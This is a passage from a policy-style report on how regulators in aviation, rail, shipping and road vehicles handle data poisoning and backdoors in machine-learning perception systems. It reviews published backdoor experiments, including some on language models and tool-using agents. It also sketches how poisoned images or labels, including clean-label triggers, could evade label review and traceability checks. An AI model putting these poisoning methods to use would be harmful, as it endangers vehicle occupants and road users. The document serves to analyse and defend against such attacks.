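One of the paper's worked examples is Daedalean's landing system, which has a single forward-looking camera. A neural network finds the runway in the image and locates its four corners. Conventional software then calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The system shows this to the pilot on a display but does not steer the aircraft. Even so, EASA assumes that its failures could contribute to "hazardous" conditions, the second most severe category.

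The developer first defines the operating domain, the range of conditions the model must handle. For the runway system, the parameters include altitude, distance, lateral deviation, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. One suggested check is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the images in every combination. Six parameters with five ranges each give 15,625 combinations, and an empty one shows where data are missing. The check can't cover everything visible from the air, and EASA acknowledges that nobody could codify all possible backgrounds.

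Under the data requirements, the developer should be able to determine the origin of the data, trace them through every processing step and show that nothing corrupted them in storage or transmission. For data from outside, such as open datasets or images bought from a contractor, the developer may treat a later stage as the "origin" if it explains how the source was managed up to that point. This is practical, since a developer often can't trace a public image back to the photographer, but it can also mean that the documented trail starts after an attacker has tampered with the data.

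When collecting data, the developer identifies the sources and checks that they cover the operating domain. In the worked example, several independent people label the runway images by marking four corners in each one, and validate them. Reviewers apply ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting samples from a batch. If a contractor does the labelling, the developer sets the required quality.

The developer then divides the data into training, validation and test sets, and no test image may appear in the other two. The runway project went further by having separate groups create the test set and the other sets, and by leaving the test images unlabelled until the test phase. An attacker who had access only to the training group's files therefore could not have put false labels into the test set as well. The project also split the data by runway, so that the model could not do well just by memorising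 runways from training.

### Training and verification

During training the developer records the settings, the loss and the results on the validation set. EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model may perform in use than in training. One version depends on the number of training examples, n, and on the VC dimension, d, which measures how complicated a pattern the type of model can fit. With probability at least 1 − δ,

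gap < √[(d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

For a million images, a d of 100,000 and a δ of 0.01, the limit is about 0.55, so a model that made errors on 1% of its training images could make errors on as many as 56% in use. That is useless as a guarantee. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for large neural networks and suggests bounds based on a large test set in the meantime. With 20,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate within about 1.2 percentage points of the measured one, with 99% confidence. But this limits only the average error on images like those in the test set. A backdoor whose trigger appears on one approach in ten million would hardly change that average.

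The developer should also show that training is stable, meaning that small changes to the data do not produce a very different model. In the runway example, the engineers repeated the training on different subsets of the images. Verification then covers performance on the test set, unusual weather and other edge cases, and adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make the model fail. EASA expects formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, to help with this, but notes that so far they can evaluate only small regions around particular inputs.

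*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting these objectives. Two developers could therefore meet the same objective with checks of very different strength.

### The security objectives

Three objectives deal with attacks directly. The developer should identify the security risks specific to machine learning, document its measures against them and verify that the measures work. EASA lists poisoning among the attacks to consider. A related provision for organisations covers unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test sets.

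Verification is the difficult part. EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. Its one example of a check for poisoning is STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant. STRIP works only if the tester has an input containing the trigger. It was also designed for models that choose between classes, so it would need adapting for a network that outputs the positions of runway corners.

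Under the guidance, developers can use an independent monitor or conventional backup to compensate for gaps in learning assurance, but not for gaps in information security.

Part-IS, the European Union's aviation rules on information security, already imposes binding duties in this area. According to EBAA (2025), the business aviation association, the rules have applied to organisations that design or produce aircraft since 16 October 2025 and to aviation authorities since 22 February 2026. EASA gives data poisoning during development as an example of a risk that Part-IS requires organisations to manage. Carmakers can still argue about whether UN Regulation 155 covers their training data, but aircraft designers would find it harder to make that argument about Part-IS because their regulator has published its position. However, Part-IS only requires organisations to manage risk, so they can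 comply without proving that any particular model is free of poisoned data.

The guidance is weakest on models that a developer buys ready-made. For these models, the data requirements apply only to the test set, and the developer can rely on the seller's documentation for much of the training process. The developer should also identify and deactivate functions it does not use. A backdoor is in a sense an unused function, but the developer cannot deactivate one it does not know about. If the developer instead adapts a pretrained model with its own images, the data objectives apply to those images but do not clearly extend to the images used for the original training.

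### Careless labels and disguised poisoning in the runway system

Suppose the runway developer has 100,000 training images and a labeller has accidentally misplaced the corners in 1% of them. A reviewer who checks 500 images at random will find about five bad labels on average and has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The labelling objective works well against such errors. The developer could also check every label automatically by comparing the marked corners with those calculated from the aircraft's recorded position and orientation.

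An attacker who moves the corners in only 100 images has about a 61% chance of escaping the same random check. Even if the reviewer finds one of these images, the batch may pass, because sampling inspection normally tolerates a few defects. The automatic comparison would be more effective, provided the attacker moved the corners by more than the measurement error.

Suppose the attacker instead uses clean-label poisoning, which leaves every label correct, and adds an orange panel to 100 images in which the runway is to the left. If the attack works, an orange panel beside a real runway will shift the estimated position to the left, though the effect might not be this neat in a system that estimates positions. Reviewers could check all 100,000 labels and find no errors.

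Traceability is the most promising defence against this attack. EASA expects the developer to be able to reproduce every step from the original image to the training set, and the runway project stored checksums, short codes that change if a file changes. If the attacker edited the images after the developer had recorded the checksums, rebuilding the training set from the original files would produce images without the panel. If the attacker edited the files earlier, the checksums would match the poisoned images. The attacker could also lay real panels beside runways before the data-collection flights, in which case the image files would be authentic.

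| Objective | Careless labels | Correctly labelled poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the operating domain | No | No, because the panel is not a parameter |
| Review of labels | Very likely | No |
| Traceability to original images | Only if processing introduced the error | Yes, if the tampering came after the first checksum |
| Independent test set | Likely, if errors are frequent enough to affect accuracy | Only if a test image contains the panel |
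| Repeated training on subsets | Possibly | Unlikely, because most subsets contain some poisoned images |
| Maps of the image areas that influence the output | Unlikely | Only if someone examines an image with the panel |
| Security measures | Not their purpose | Can prevent access, but are hard to verify |

### From guidance to rules in 2025 and 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. Under the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, it will first create a general framework and then adapt the rules for individual parts of aviation, including the certification of new designs.

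EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to the agency's summary, it contains detailed specifications that respond to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. Those requirements include provisions on data management and poisoning, so aviation should eventually have its own version of them. In remarks quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency said it would classify AI systems by their level of authority instead of treating AI as a simple software update.

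The general specifications will have limited effect until a second proposal connects them to the existing aviation regulations. Unmanned Airspace (2025) reported that EASA planned this proposal for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for individual parts of aviation.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds other AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. Consultation closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* is a special condition, a requirement that an authority writes for a novel feature that the normal rules do not cover. It builds on EASA's earlier guidance.

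Industry is writing a standard that could supply some of the missing methods. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked on AI since 2019, and its machine-learning standard will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee finalised a seventh draft in 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's list of documents gave a target of 31 December 2026. The standard still appears to be a draft. Once it is final, authorities could recognise it as a way to meet their requirements, as they have with DO-178C.

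### Frozen models and changes to an approved design

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned model is frozen before approval, so the authority can assess the version that will fly. The safety evidence for a learning model would have to be renewed continually because the model keeps changing in service. EASA makes the same distinction but is stricter, and does not currently accept applications with models that learn in operation.

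Freezing the model prevents an attacker from changing it after approval through what the aircraft's camera records, but it does not address poisoning that took place before the freeze. The developer can still train a new version on the ground and install it as a design change.

European rules classify a change to a certified design as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. An approved design organisation can normally classify changes and approve minor ones itself, but major changes generally go to EASA. A very extensive change needs a new type certificate. The FAA uses a similar distinction.

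The classification therefore largely determines whether the authority sees a retrained model. Under EASA's general guidance, a change to the most critical software is major if a failure could have serious effects, unless the change only alters a parameter value within a range the developer has already verified. Retraining should not qualify for this exception, because developers do not verify ranges for millions of weights in combination, and a set of individually ordinary values can still produce a backdoor. But the exception was plainly written with conventional software in mind, and a company might argue that it covers retraining because weights are parameters, so it would be better to exclude weights explicitly.

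A table in the concept paper lists the objectives that a developer must meet again after four kinds of change: a new place of use, a new function, new development tools or a new onboard computer. If a runway system moves to a new airport, for example, the developer must repeat the data collection and checking. Retraining with more images for the same airports does not fit neatly into any of the four categories.

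### Trains

In the European Union, the EU Agency for Railways or a national authority authorises new types of train. Companies must also assess technical, operational and organisational changes under a common safety method, Regulation 402/2013. The company proposing a change first decides whether it is significant, taking into account how serious a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and how easily the company could monitor or reverse it.

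For a significant change, the company identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessment body then checks whether the company applied the method properly and whether the results are sound.

A camera that takes over the driver's lookout would almost certainly count as significant. Learned obstacle detection has little established practice and no long-serving system to compare it with, so the company would probably have to estimate the risk explicitly. The method includes numerical targets for this, such as no more than one failure per billion operating hours where a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident. Such a target makes sense for components that fail at random, but a backdoor may never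 cause a failure until somebody places the trigger beside the track, and may then cause one every time a train passes. To estimate the failure rate, the company would have to estimate how often an attacker will act, and there are no useful statistics for that.

Neither the common safety method nor the EU's technical specifications for trains include a rule on training data. An assessor could still ask about poisoning as a hazard, but this depends on the assessor's expertise and on the company. If the company decides that a change is not significant, an independent assessment is not compulsory, and it might decide that retraining a model is not a significant change. It would have to document its reasons, but the assessor who examined the original model might never see the retrained one.

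European rail research has concentrated on getting obstacle detection to work. A train can need a kilometre or more to stop, so the system has to recognise a person or a fallen tree when either covers only a few pixels. The EU-funded SMART and SMART2 projects built prototypes that combined ordinary and thermal cameras with other sensors, and SMART2 added equipment beside the track and on drones. Real images of obstacles on railway lines are scarce, so researchers share data. German rail organisations, for example, have published OSDaR23, an open dataset of labelled recordings. Sharing helps smaller developers, but a poisoned image in a popular dataset could affect several companies' models.

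### Ships

The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, is responsible for the ship's safety certificates. It usually delegates much of the inspection to a classification society, a private organisation such as DNV or Lloyd's Register that also writes technical rules for ships.

The EU's Marine Equipment Directive covers ship equipment that must be approved under international conventions, such as radar and electronic chart displays. An independent body examines a sample of the design against international standards and checks how the manufacturer controls production. A camera system that recognises other vessels is normally optional, so it falls outside this procedure. The directive also has no rule on training data.

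The classification societies' common cybersecurity requirements, E26 and E27, apply to new ships contracted since 1 July 2024. They include rules on network protection, access control and secure software development by equipment suppliers. They do not set requirements for training data either, so a supplier could secure its software and still train the model on photographs from an unknown source. DNV's recommended practices on AI and data quality are voluntary unless a shipowner requires them in a contract.

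The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been preparing a code for autonomous ships. It sets goals for functions such as navigation and leaves designers considerable freedom in how to meet them. The IMO planned a voluntary version for May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Until then the code cannot impose a binding rule on training data. A flag state that wants to know where a ship's training images came from will have to ask when it decides whether the autonomous system is as safe as the crew or equipment it replaces.

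## Experiments with poisoned perception models

An authority deciding how closely to question a manufacturer about its training images should consider how much damage a few poisoned images can do. Researchers have studied this since 2017 by deliberately poisoning models and comparing their performance with and without the trigger.

### Traffic signs

The yellow square in the running example comes from the first traffic-sign backdoor, described in *BadNets*. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a public dataset of 8,612 pictures of US road signs and a network that finds the signs in a picture and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added a yellow square about the size of a sticky note to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. Two other versions replaced the square with a small picture of a bomb or a flower. *BadNets* does not report what share of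 the sign pictures was poisoned, but in a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, 10% was enough.

The three networks misread 90% to 94% of the stop signs that carried a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a network trained without tampering. On those averages, a buyer would probably have accepted any of them. Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell further, from 88% to between 76% and 85%. But a buyer could detect this fall only by training an untampered network for comparison, which would defeat the purpose of buying a finished one.

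Nearly all of these experiments used stored images. In the one exception, the researchers stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign in the photograph as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but it did show that a backdoor learned from edited pictures can respond to a real sticker.

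Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a dishonest contractor who carried out the whole training. Such an attacker is more powerful than someone who only labels photographs, because the contractor can change the training settings as well as the data.

### Lane detection

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) assumes a weaker attacker, who supplies or annotates some of the images and does not know which algorithm the developer will use. The trigger is a pair of traffic cones in a particular arrangement, which the researchers did not find when they searched common traffic datasets. They poisoned between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%) and trained four lane detectors that work in different ways.

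A lane detector outputs lines instead of classes, so Han and colleagues measured the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction the model predicted. On ordinary images, the average error stayed below three degrees, about the same as for an unpoisoned model. With the cones present, it rose to between 16 and 26 degrees, depending on the detector and the number of poisoned images. A car that held a 20-degree error for 20 metres would end up about seven metres, or roughly two lanes, to one side.

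In that version, a reviewer could have spotted the false lane markings. For a second version, the researchers altered 100 pictures of left-hand bends and 100 of right-hand bends so that they still looked normal at full size, with correct annotations and no cones. The pictures changed only when the training software shrank them, a routine step that people rarely inspect, so a reviewer who checked the full-size pictures, as most would, could not have found the tampering. The models trained on them made errors of 21 to 35 degrees when the cones were present.

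Han and colleagues also tried their attacks on two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development vehicle and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. The small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. They present these trials mainly through pictures and videos. The trials show that a backdoor can make a moving vehicle leave its path, but not how often this would happen.

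A moving car's camera records a trigger from changing angles and in changing light, and earlier attacks on lane detection worked poorly under these conditions. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a trigger without a fixed shape, which resembles spots of mud on the road or the lens. In digital and physical tests, its success rate was on average about 25% higher than that of earlier attacks. Investigators would find such a trigger hard to distinguish from ordinary dirt. But real mud might also activate the backdoor by accident, which would make testers more likely to find it than a backdoor triggered by an unusual pattern of cones.

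### Object detection and lidar

An object detector has to find each object, draw a box around it and name its class, so an attacker can make it miss an object, draw the box in the wrong place or size, or name the wrong class. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes earlier attacks on camera images that achieved several of these effects and also made detectors report objects that were not there. Most of the earlier lidar attacks it reviews depend on false labels or boxes in the training data.

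Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence, in *MOBA*, that a lidar backdoor works with a real object. They used a simulated trigger and false boxes to poison 15% of the training data in KITTI, a public driving dataset with 3,712 training samples. They then made a physical version of the trigger, disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign and fixed it to the rear window of a car. They recorded about 500 samples at various distances and angles with a lidar sensor and a camera.

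On these recordings, three lidar detectors scored attack success rates of 90% to 94%. Chaturvedi and colleagues define success here as the proportion by which the box around the car shrinks, not how often the attack worked. A box a tenth of the right size is badly wrong about where the car ends. In another version, the attacker tried to make the car disappear altogether, and one detector lost 95% of the boxes. On clean data, the poisoned detectors still achieved a mean average precision of about 90%, a standard score that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

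Two older attacks, adapted to use the same sign, had success rates of only 34% to 50% on the same recordings. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the difference to how real materials reflect laser light, which the older methods ignored. Paper signs that looked much like the real trigger also succeeded only about 50% of the time. The success rate in a purely digital test may therefore be a poor predictor of the success rate on a road, and an inspector who copied a suspicious sign in the wrong material could underestimate the backdoor.

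A poisoning rate of 15% means more than 550 samples, which is a lot for an attacker to alter unnoticed, though the researchers say the attack also works at lower rates. Parsons and Li needed only 16 of 3,260 KITTI frames (0.5%) and left every label correct. Their trigger is a dense cluster of lidar points attached to cars in the training data. After training, the detector mistook 73% of pedestrians and cyclists carrying the cluster for cars.

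This result is weaker than it first appears. Repeating the experiment with a random cluster of points instead of the optimised one disrupted the detection of every pedestrian and cyclist, compared with 99% for the optimised cluster. Optimisation did change the kind of error, since with the random cluster the detector labelled only 42% of the targets as cars and missed the rest. The main comparison does not include an unpoisoned detector shown the same clusters, so it is unclear how much of the disruption comes from poisoning and how much from putting a thousand extra points on top of a person.

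The detector's score on clean data also fell by six points, to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute this to the additional training rather than the poison, because the model trained with random clusters lost nearly eight points. They may well be right, but a supplier with a clean baseline would want to explain the drop. The experiment used one training run and inserted every trigger digitally. The optimisation started from a sphere two metres across, which a cyclist would struggle to carry unnoticed. The researchers consider a physical version plausible but leave it for future work.

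### Driving models

Recent experiments give some support to Japan's concern about end-to-end systems, because they show that a fault planted in one part of a driving model can cause a wrong decision in another.

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a driving system made up of a world model, which predicts what will happen next from front-camera video, and a planner, which uses the prediction to choose the car's path. The researchers poisoned 5% of the video clips they used to fine-tune the world model, so that it learned to predict an empty road when the video showed an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet. They trained the planner only on clean driving data.

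In 86% of the test clips with the rider, the world model erased the rider and the planner drove on when it should have slowed or stopped. The rate was 70% when 2.5% of the clips were poisoned, and 12.5% with an unpoisoned world model. On ordinary clips, the poisoned system planned slightly better than the unpoisoned one. An auditor who examined only the planner and its training data would have found nothing wrong.

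The backdoor sometimes activated without its exact trigger. A rider in blue set it off in 25% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 31%, roughly twice the rate at which the unpoisoned system failed with the yellow rider. A tester who knew nothing about yellow helmets might therefore still notice that the system had trouble with riders in general.

Other recent studies use triggers that a roadside inspection would not find. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, for example, combines graffiti in the image with a trigger in the accompanying text.

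The 2026 paper tested this on a model that answers written questions about driving scenes, using stored pictures. With 2.5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases and was never activated without the trigger. Anyone who examined the road afterwards would find only the graffiti, which is half of the trigger. The other half is in the text that the model receives, so the attacker needs some way to influence that text.

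In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the way several nearby vehicles move, so it leaves no object behind. The experiments took place in simulation.

The table compares the main experiments. Their success rates measure different things, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean a more dangerous attack.

| Experiment | Task | Data poisoned | Performance without trigger | Result with trigger | Tried on |
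|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Traffic signs | Not reported for signs | 87–90% accuracy, against 90% unpoisoned | 90–94% of stop signs read as speed limits | Stored images and one photographed sign |
| Han and colleagues, false annotations | Lane detection | 0.6–2.8% | Practically unchanged | Direction wrong by 16–26 degrees | Stored images and two test vehicles |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | Lidar detection | 15% | Score of about 90% | Boxes 90–94% smaller | Recordings of a real object |
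| Parsons and Li | Lidar detection | 0.5% | Score down six points | 73% of pedestrians and cyclists detected as cars | Simulated triggers in stored scans |
| Shuai and colleagues | Prediction and planning | 5% | Slightly better | Rider erased and car drove on in 86% of clips | Edited, stored video |

Most of these models would probably have passed an accuracy test on clean data. Experiments on signs, lanes and planning have all supported this finding, which does not depend on whether the attacks would work on a real road.

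### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Most of these studies express the amount of poison as a share of the training data. A larger dataset protects the supplier if an attack's success depends on that share, because the attacker then has to tamper with more images. If a fixed number of poisoned images is enough, collecting more clean data hardly helps.

The best evidence for a fixed number comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models,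 those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of finished models.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a comparable result for language models that operate software tools. Across 161 training runs, no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 examples. The threshold evidently depends on the task, since 250 poisoned documents were enough for Souly and colleagues. In both studies, adding clean data did little to reduce the effect of a given number of poisoned examples.

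Attacks that aim to lower a model's overall accuracy seem to behave differently from backdoors. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that larger training sets appear to be harder to poison in this way. This may be because such an attack has to outweigh the clean examples, whereas a backdoor concerns inputs that the clean examples do not contain. The same reasoning would apply to cameras as much as to text, but the experiments on perception do not settle whether it is correct.

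When Han and colleagues increased the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100, the error of one lane detector rose only from 22.3 to 24.6 degrees, so the first 20 accounted for most of the effect. Parsons and Li likewise found that their attack stopped improving once they had poisoned 5% to 10% of the frames. But both studies, like that of Shuai and colleagues, kept the dataset size fixed, so they cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the dataset. Separating the two would require planting the same 20 images in datasets of, say, 4,000, 40,000 and 400,000 images.

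For the supplier with 160,000 training photographs, the chance of catching an attack depends heavily on whether the attacker must alter a certain share of the photographs or only a certain number. If the share matters, the smallest one Han and colleagues used (0.55%) means altering about 880 photographs, and a random check of 500 has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the number matters, 20 photographs could be enough, and the same check has a 6% chance of including any. The reviewer would still have to recognise an altered photograph. Until there is evidence from perception models, an authority would be unwise to accept the size of a dataset as protection.

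### From stored images to real vehicles

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on attacks against AI in vehicles and finds few poisoning studies. It rates how concrete a threat is on a four-level scale. At level one, researchers have shown a weakness in a type of model that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as recognising faces. At level two, the task is relevant to driving, and at level three, the experiment includes a vehicle or similar test platform. Level four is a reported case on the road, and the survey includes none for poisoning.

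Of the seven poisoning studies in the survey's table, six were at level two and one, on lane detection, reached level three with a small test vehicle. The newer experiments are much the same. Chaturvedi and colleagues used a real object and real sensors, but no vehicle acted on the detectors' output. The studies by Parsons and Li and by Shuai and colleagues used only stored data, which puts them at level two.

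The datasets are small by industrial standards. KITTI and the lane dataset each have fewer than 4,000 training images or scans, and Shuai and colleagues used about 28,000 short clips. Parsons and Li, like Shuai and colleagues, started from finished models and added the poison during a final round of training. These experiments did not test whether the effect would be weaker if the poisoned examples were spread through a long training run from the beginning.

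Researchers disagree about how much access an attacker could realistically get. Parsons and Li consider false labels implausible, because companies either review the labels they buy or keep tight control of their own labelling. Han and colleagues regard a malicious labelling company as an easy route, since developers commonly buy annotations from outside. Both could be right about different companies, so an authority would have to check how each supplier obtains its labels. The attacker Parsons and Li describe needs only to place an object where data-collection vehicles will scan it, but in their experiment they edited the scans directly.

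Another common objection is that many of these tests use single images, whereas a car's camera captures the same sign in many frames, which the system can combine. Combining frames helps against weak attacks but not strong ones. Suppose the recogniser takes a majority vote over five frames. If the trigger causes a misreading in 40% of frames, and the frames are independent, the vote is wrong 32% of the time. If the trigger works in 90% of frames, the vote is wrong 99% of the time. Real frames are not independent, and the reading can also change with distance. The recogniser may read "30" correctly from 60 metres away, where the sticker is too small to detect, and then misread the sign closer up. The system then needs a rule for choosing between the two readings.

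Persistence across frames can even help the attacker when a model processes video. Shuai and colleagues' attack succeeded in 86% of clips when the rider was visible in all four of the frames the model received, but in 65% when some clips showed the rider in fewer frames. Their test covered only short clips, and the planner's decisions did not affect the subsequent camera images. In a moving car, the system would make a new prediction moments later and might recover, or other safety functions might brake.

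Vehicles also often combine several sensors, but a camera does not necessarily correct errors caused by poisoned lidar data. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested a model that fuses the two. They put the simulated trigger only into the lidar data and left the camera images unchanged, yet the attack scored 96%, slightly higher than on the detectors that used lidar alone. The fusion model had learned from the same false boxes, so it had also learned to disregard the camera images. A second sensor is more likely to help if its model is trained on separate data and the system compares the two results. In the running example, the system could detect a conflict between a map that gives the limit as 30 and a camera that reads 80, provided it does not simply accept the camera reading.

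## What type tests can and cannot reveal

Most of the poisoned models in the published experiments performed well on ordinary stored images. An approval test is more demanding because a complete vehicle must drive safely through situations that an authority helped choose. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles describe such tests in some detail.

### The three test settings in practice

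The authority or its technical service must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and the European Commission does not allow approval based on simulation alone. On a test track, the vehicle has to keep its lane for at least five minutes, follow a braking car and react to vehicles that cut in. It must avoid a pedestrian target crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist target at 15 km/h, and obstacles such as a dustbin or a fallen traffic sign. It must not brake hard for a small branch or a manhole lid.

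On public roads, assessors watch how the vehicle handles junctions, roundabouts, roadworks marked by cones, and different speed-limit signs. The sign test would expose a recogniser that often confuses "30" with "80", but it would probably miss one poisoned to misread only signs with a yellow square on them, because few signs on an ordinary route have one.

The manufacturer declares the limits within which the system works. The authority then chooses combinations of speed, target, position and lane curvature, and can add scenarios from within the operating domain. Since March 2026, the European Commission has let manufacturers of automated parking systems select the relevant scenarios from a list, though the authority can demand more and sets the pass and fail criteria. One parking test uses a target the size of the smallest road user that the manufacturer says the system can detect. Testers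 place it in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp.

Nobody can test every condition, so the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle is also safe in untested conditions. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) helps authorities and manufacturers apply the rules but offers no guidance on the physical tests.

UN Regulation 185 leaves the choice of tests more open. Authorities can run "confirmatory" tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of how assessors might choose the scenarios. According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may consider the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case, and may test virtually. If the safety case contains no claim about tampering, they have little reason to test how the system responds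 to a sign with a sticker on it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a June 2026 proposal to amend the draft of the parallel global regulation would clarify that its detailed track-test provisions apply when such a test is conducted or required. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) described confirmatory testing under the draft as a possibility and warned the US regulator that, without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a documentation exercise. In its survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

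### When a simulation counts as evidence

The European Commission lists five properties that determine whether a simulator is credible: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the driving system and its operating domain. The manufacturer compares simulated and real results, such as detection rates, positions and the moment when braking begins. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the results and allow a safety margin for it. The authority reviews the documents and may run its own physical tests.

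Suppose the sign recogniser first reads a "30" sign at an average distance of 62 metres on the track and 65 metres in the simulator. If the manufacturer has justified a tolerance of five metres, the simulator passes on this measure. However, the comparison used only clean signs, so it does not establish that the simulator is reliable for a sign with a sticker.

The Commission also requires a traceable record of the data the manufacturer used to validate the simulator. The same annex contains no such requirement for the data that trained the perception model, even though errors in that data can affect every car that uses the model.

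Some simulations give the planning software a finished list of objects without running the perception model, so a backdoor in the sign recogniser has no effect. Ciuffo and colleagues describe one method that adds statistical models of the system's limitations, such as increased sensor noise. A backdoor would appear in such a simulation only if somebody had known about it and included it.

Another of their methods replays recordings of entire real trips through a particular version of the software. If the replay includes the raw sensor data, the perception model processes what the cameras recorded, including any trigger that happened to be beside the road. This makes it the more useful method for finding poisoning by chance.

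*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) considers real-world tests indispensable because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. The later lidar experiments by Chaturvedi and colleagues support this, since a trigger's material strongly affected whether it worked.

### What a run without failures proves

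Suppose a recogniser has an unknown failure rate p and passes n independent tests without a failure. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation works well when p is small. The bound is 1% after 300 tests without a failure and 0.03% after 10,000.

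The tests must be independent. If a car drives past 1,000 signs and its camera takes 60 pictures of each, the supplier has 60,000 pictures but closer to 1,000 independent tests. Counting the pictures would give a bound of 0.005%, whereas counting the signs gives 0.3%.

The formula also shows why road tests alone cannot prove that an automated vehicle is safe. The Commission mentions one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target, though manufacturers may use other measures. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets that target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate them, and a software change during that time could invalidate the earlier hours.

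The bound applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as the tests, which is the more serious limitation for poisoning. A backdoor adds about q × s to the average failure rate, where q is the share of scenes that contain the trigger and s is the attack success rate. If the trigger appears by chance in one scene in ten million and works 90% of the time, it adds about nine failures per 100 million scenes. That is far below the bound from 10,000 successful tests, so the recogniser can satisfy the bound and still have the backdoor.

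The bound on the failure rate remains correct for the roads the testers sampled. Suppose the attacker then puts a yellow sticker, the trigger, on the sign outside a school. For cars approaching that sign, the probability q of encountering the trigger rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1, and the failure rate rises to 90%.

Natural hazards such as heavy rain do not become more common because testers left them out. Weighting scenarios by how often they occur, as Ciuffo and colleagues suggest, therefore makes sense for estimating accidental risk. They restrict their statistical methods to shortcomings in how the system works. For the remaining risk from security attacks, they note that experience is limited and refer manufacturers to UN Regulation 155, which does not mention training data.

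### The chance of meeting the trigger

If a random scene contains the trigger with probability q, the probability that at least one of N random scenes contains it is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at one in ten million and N at 100,000, this is about 1%. The table gives the result for other values.

| How often the trigger appears by chance | 1,000 scenes | 100,000 scenes | 10 million scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
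| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

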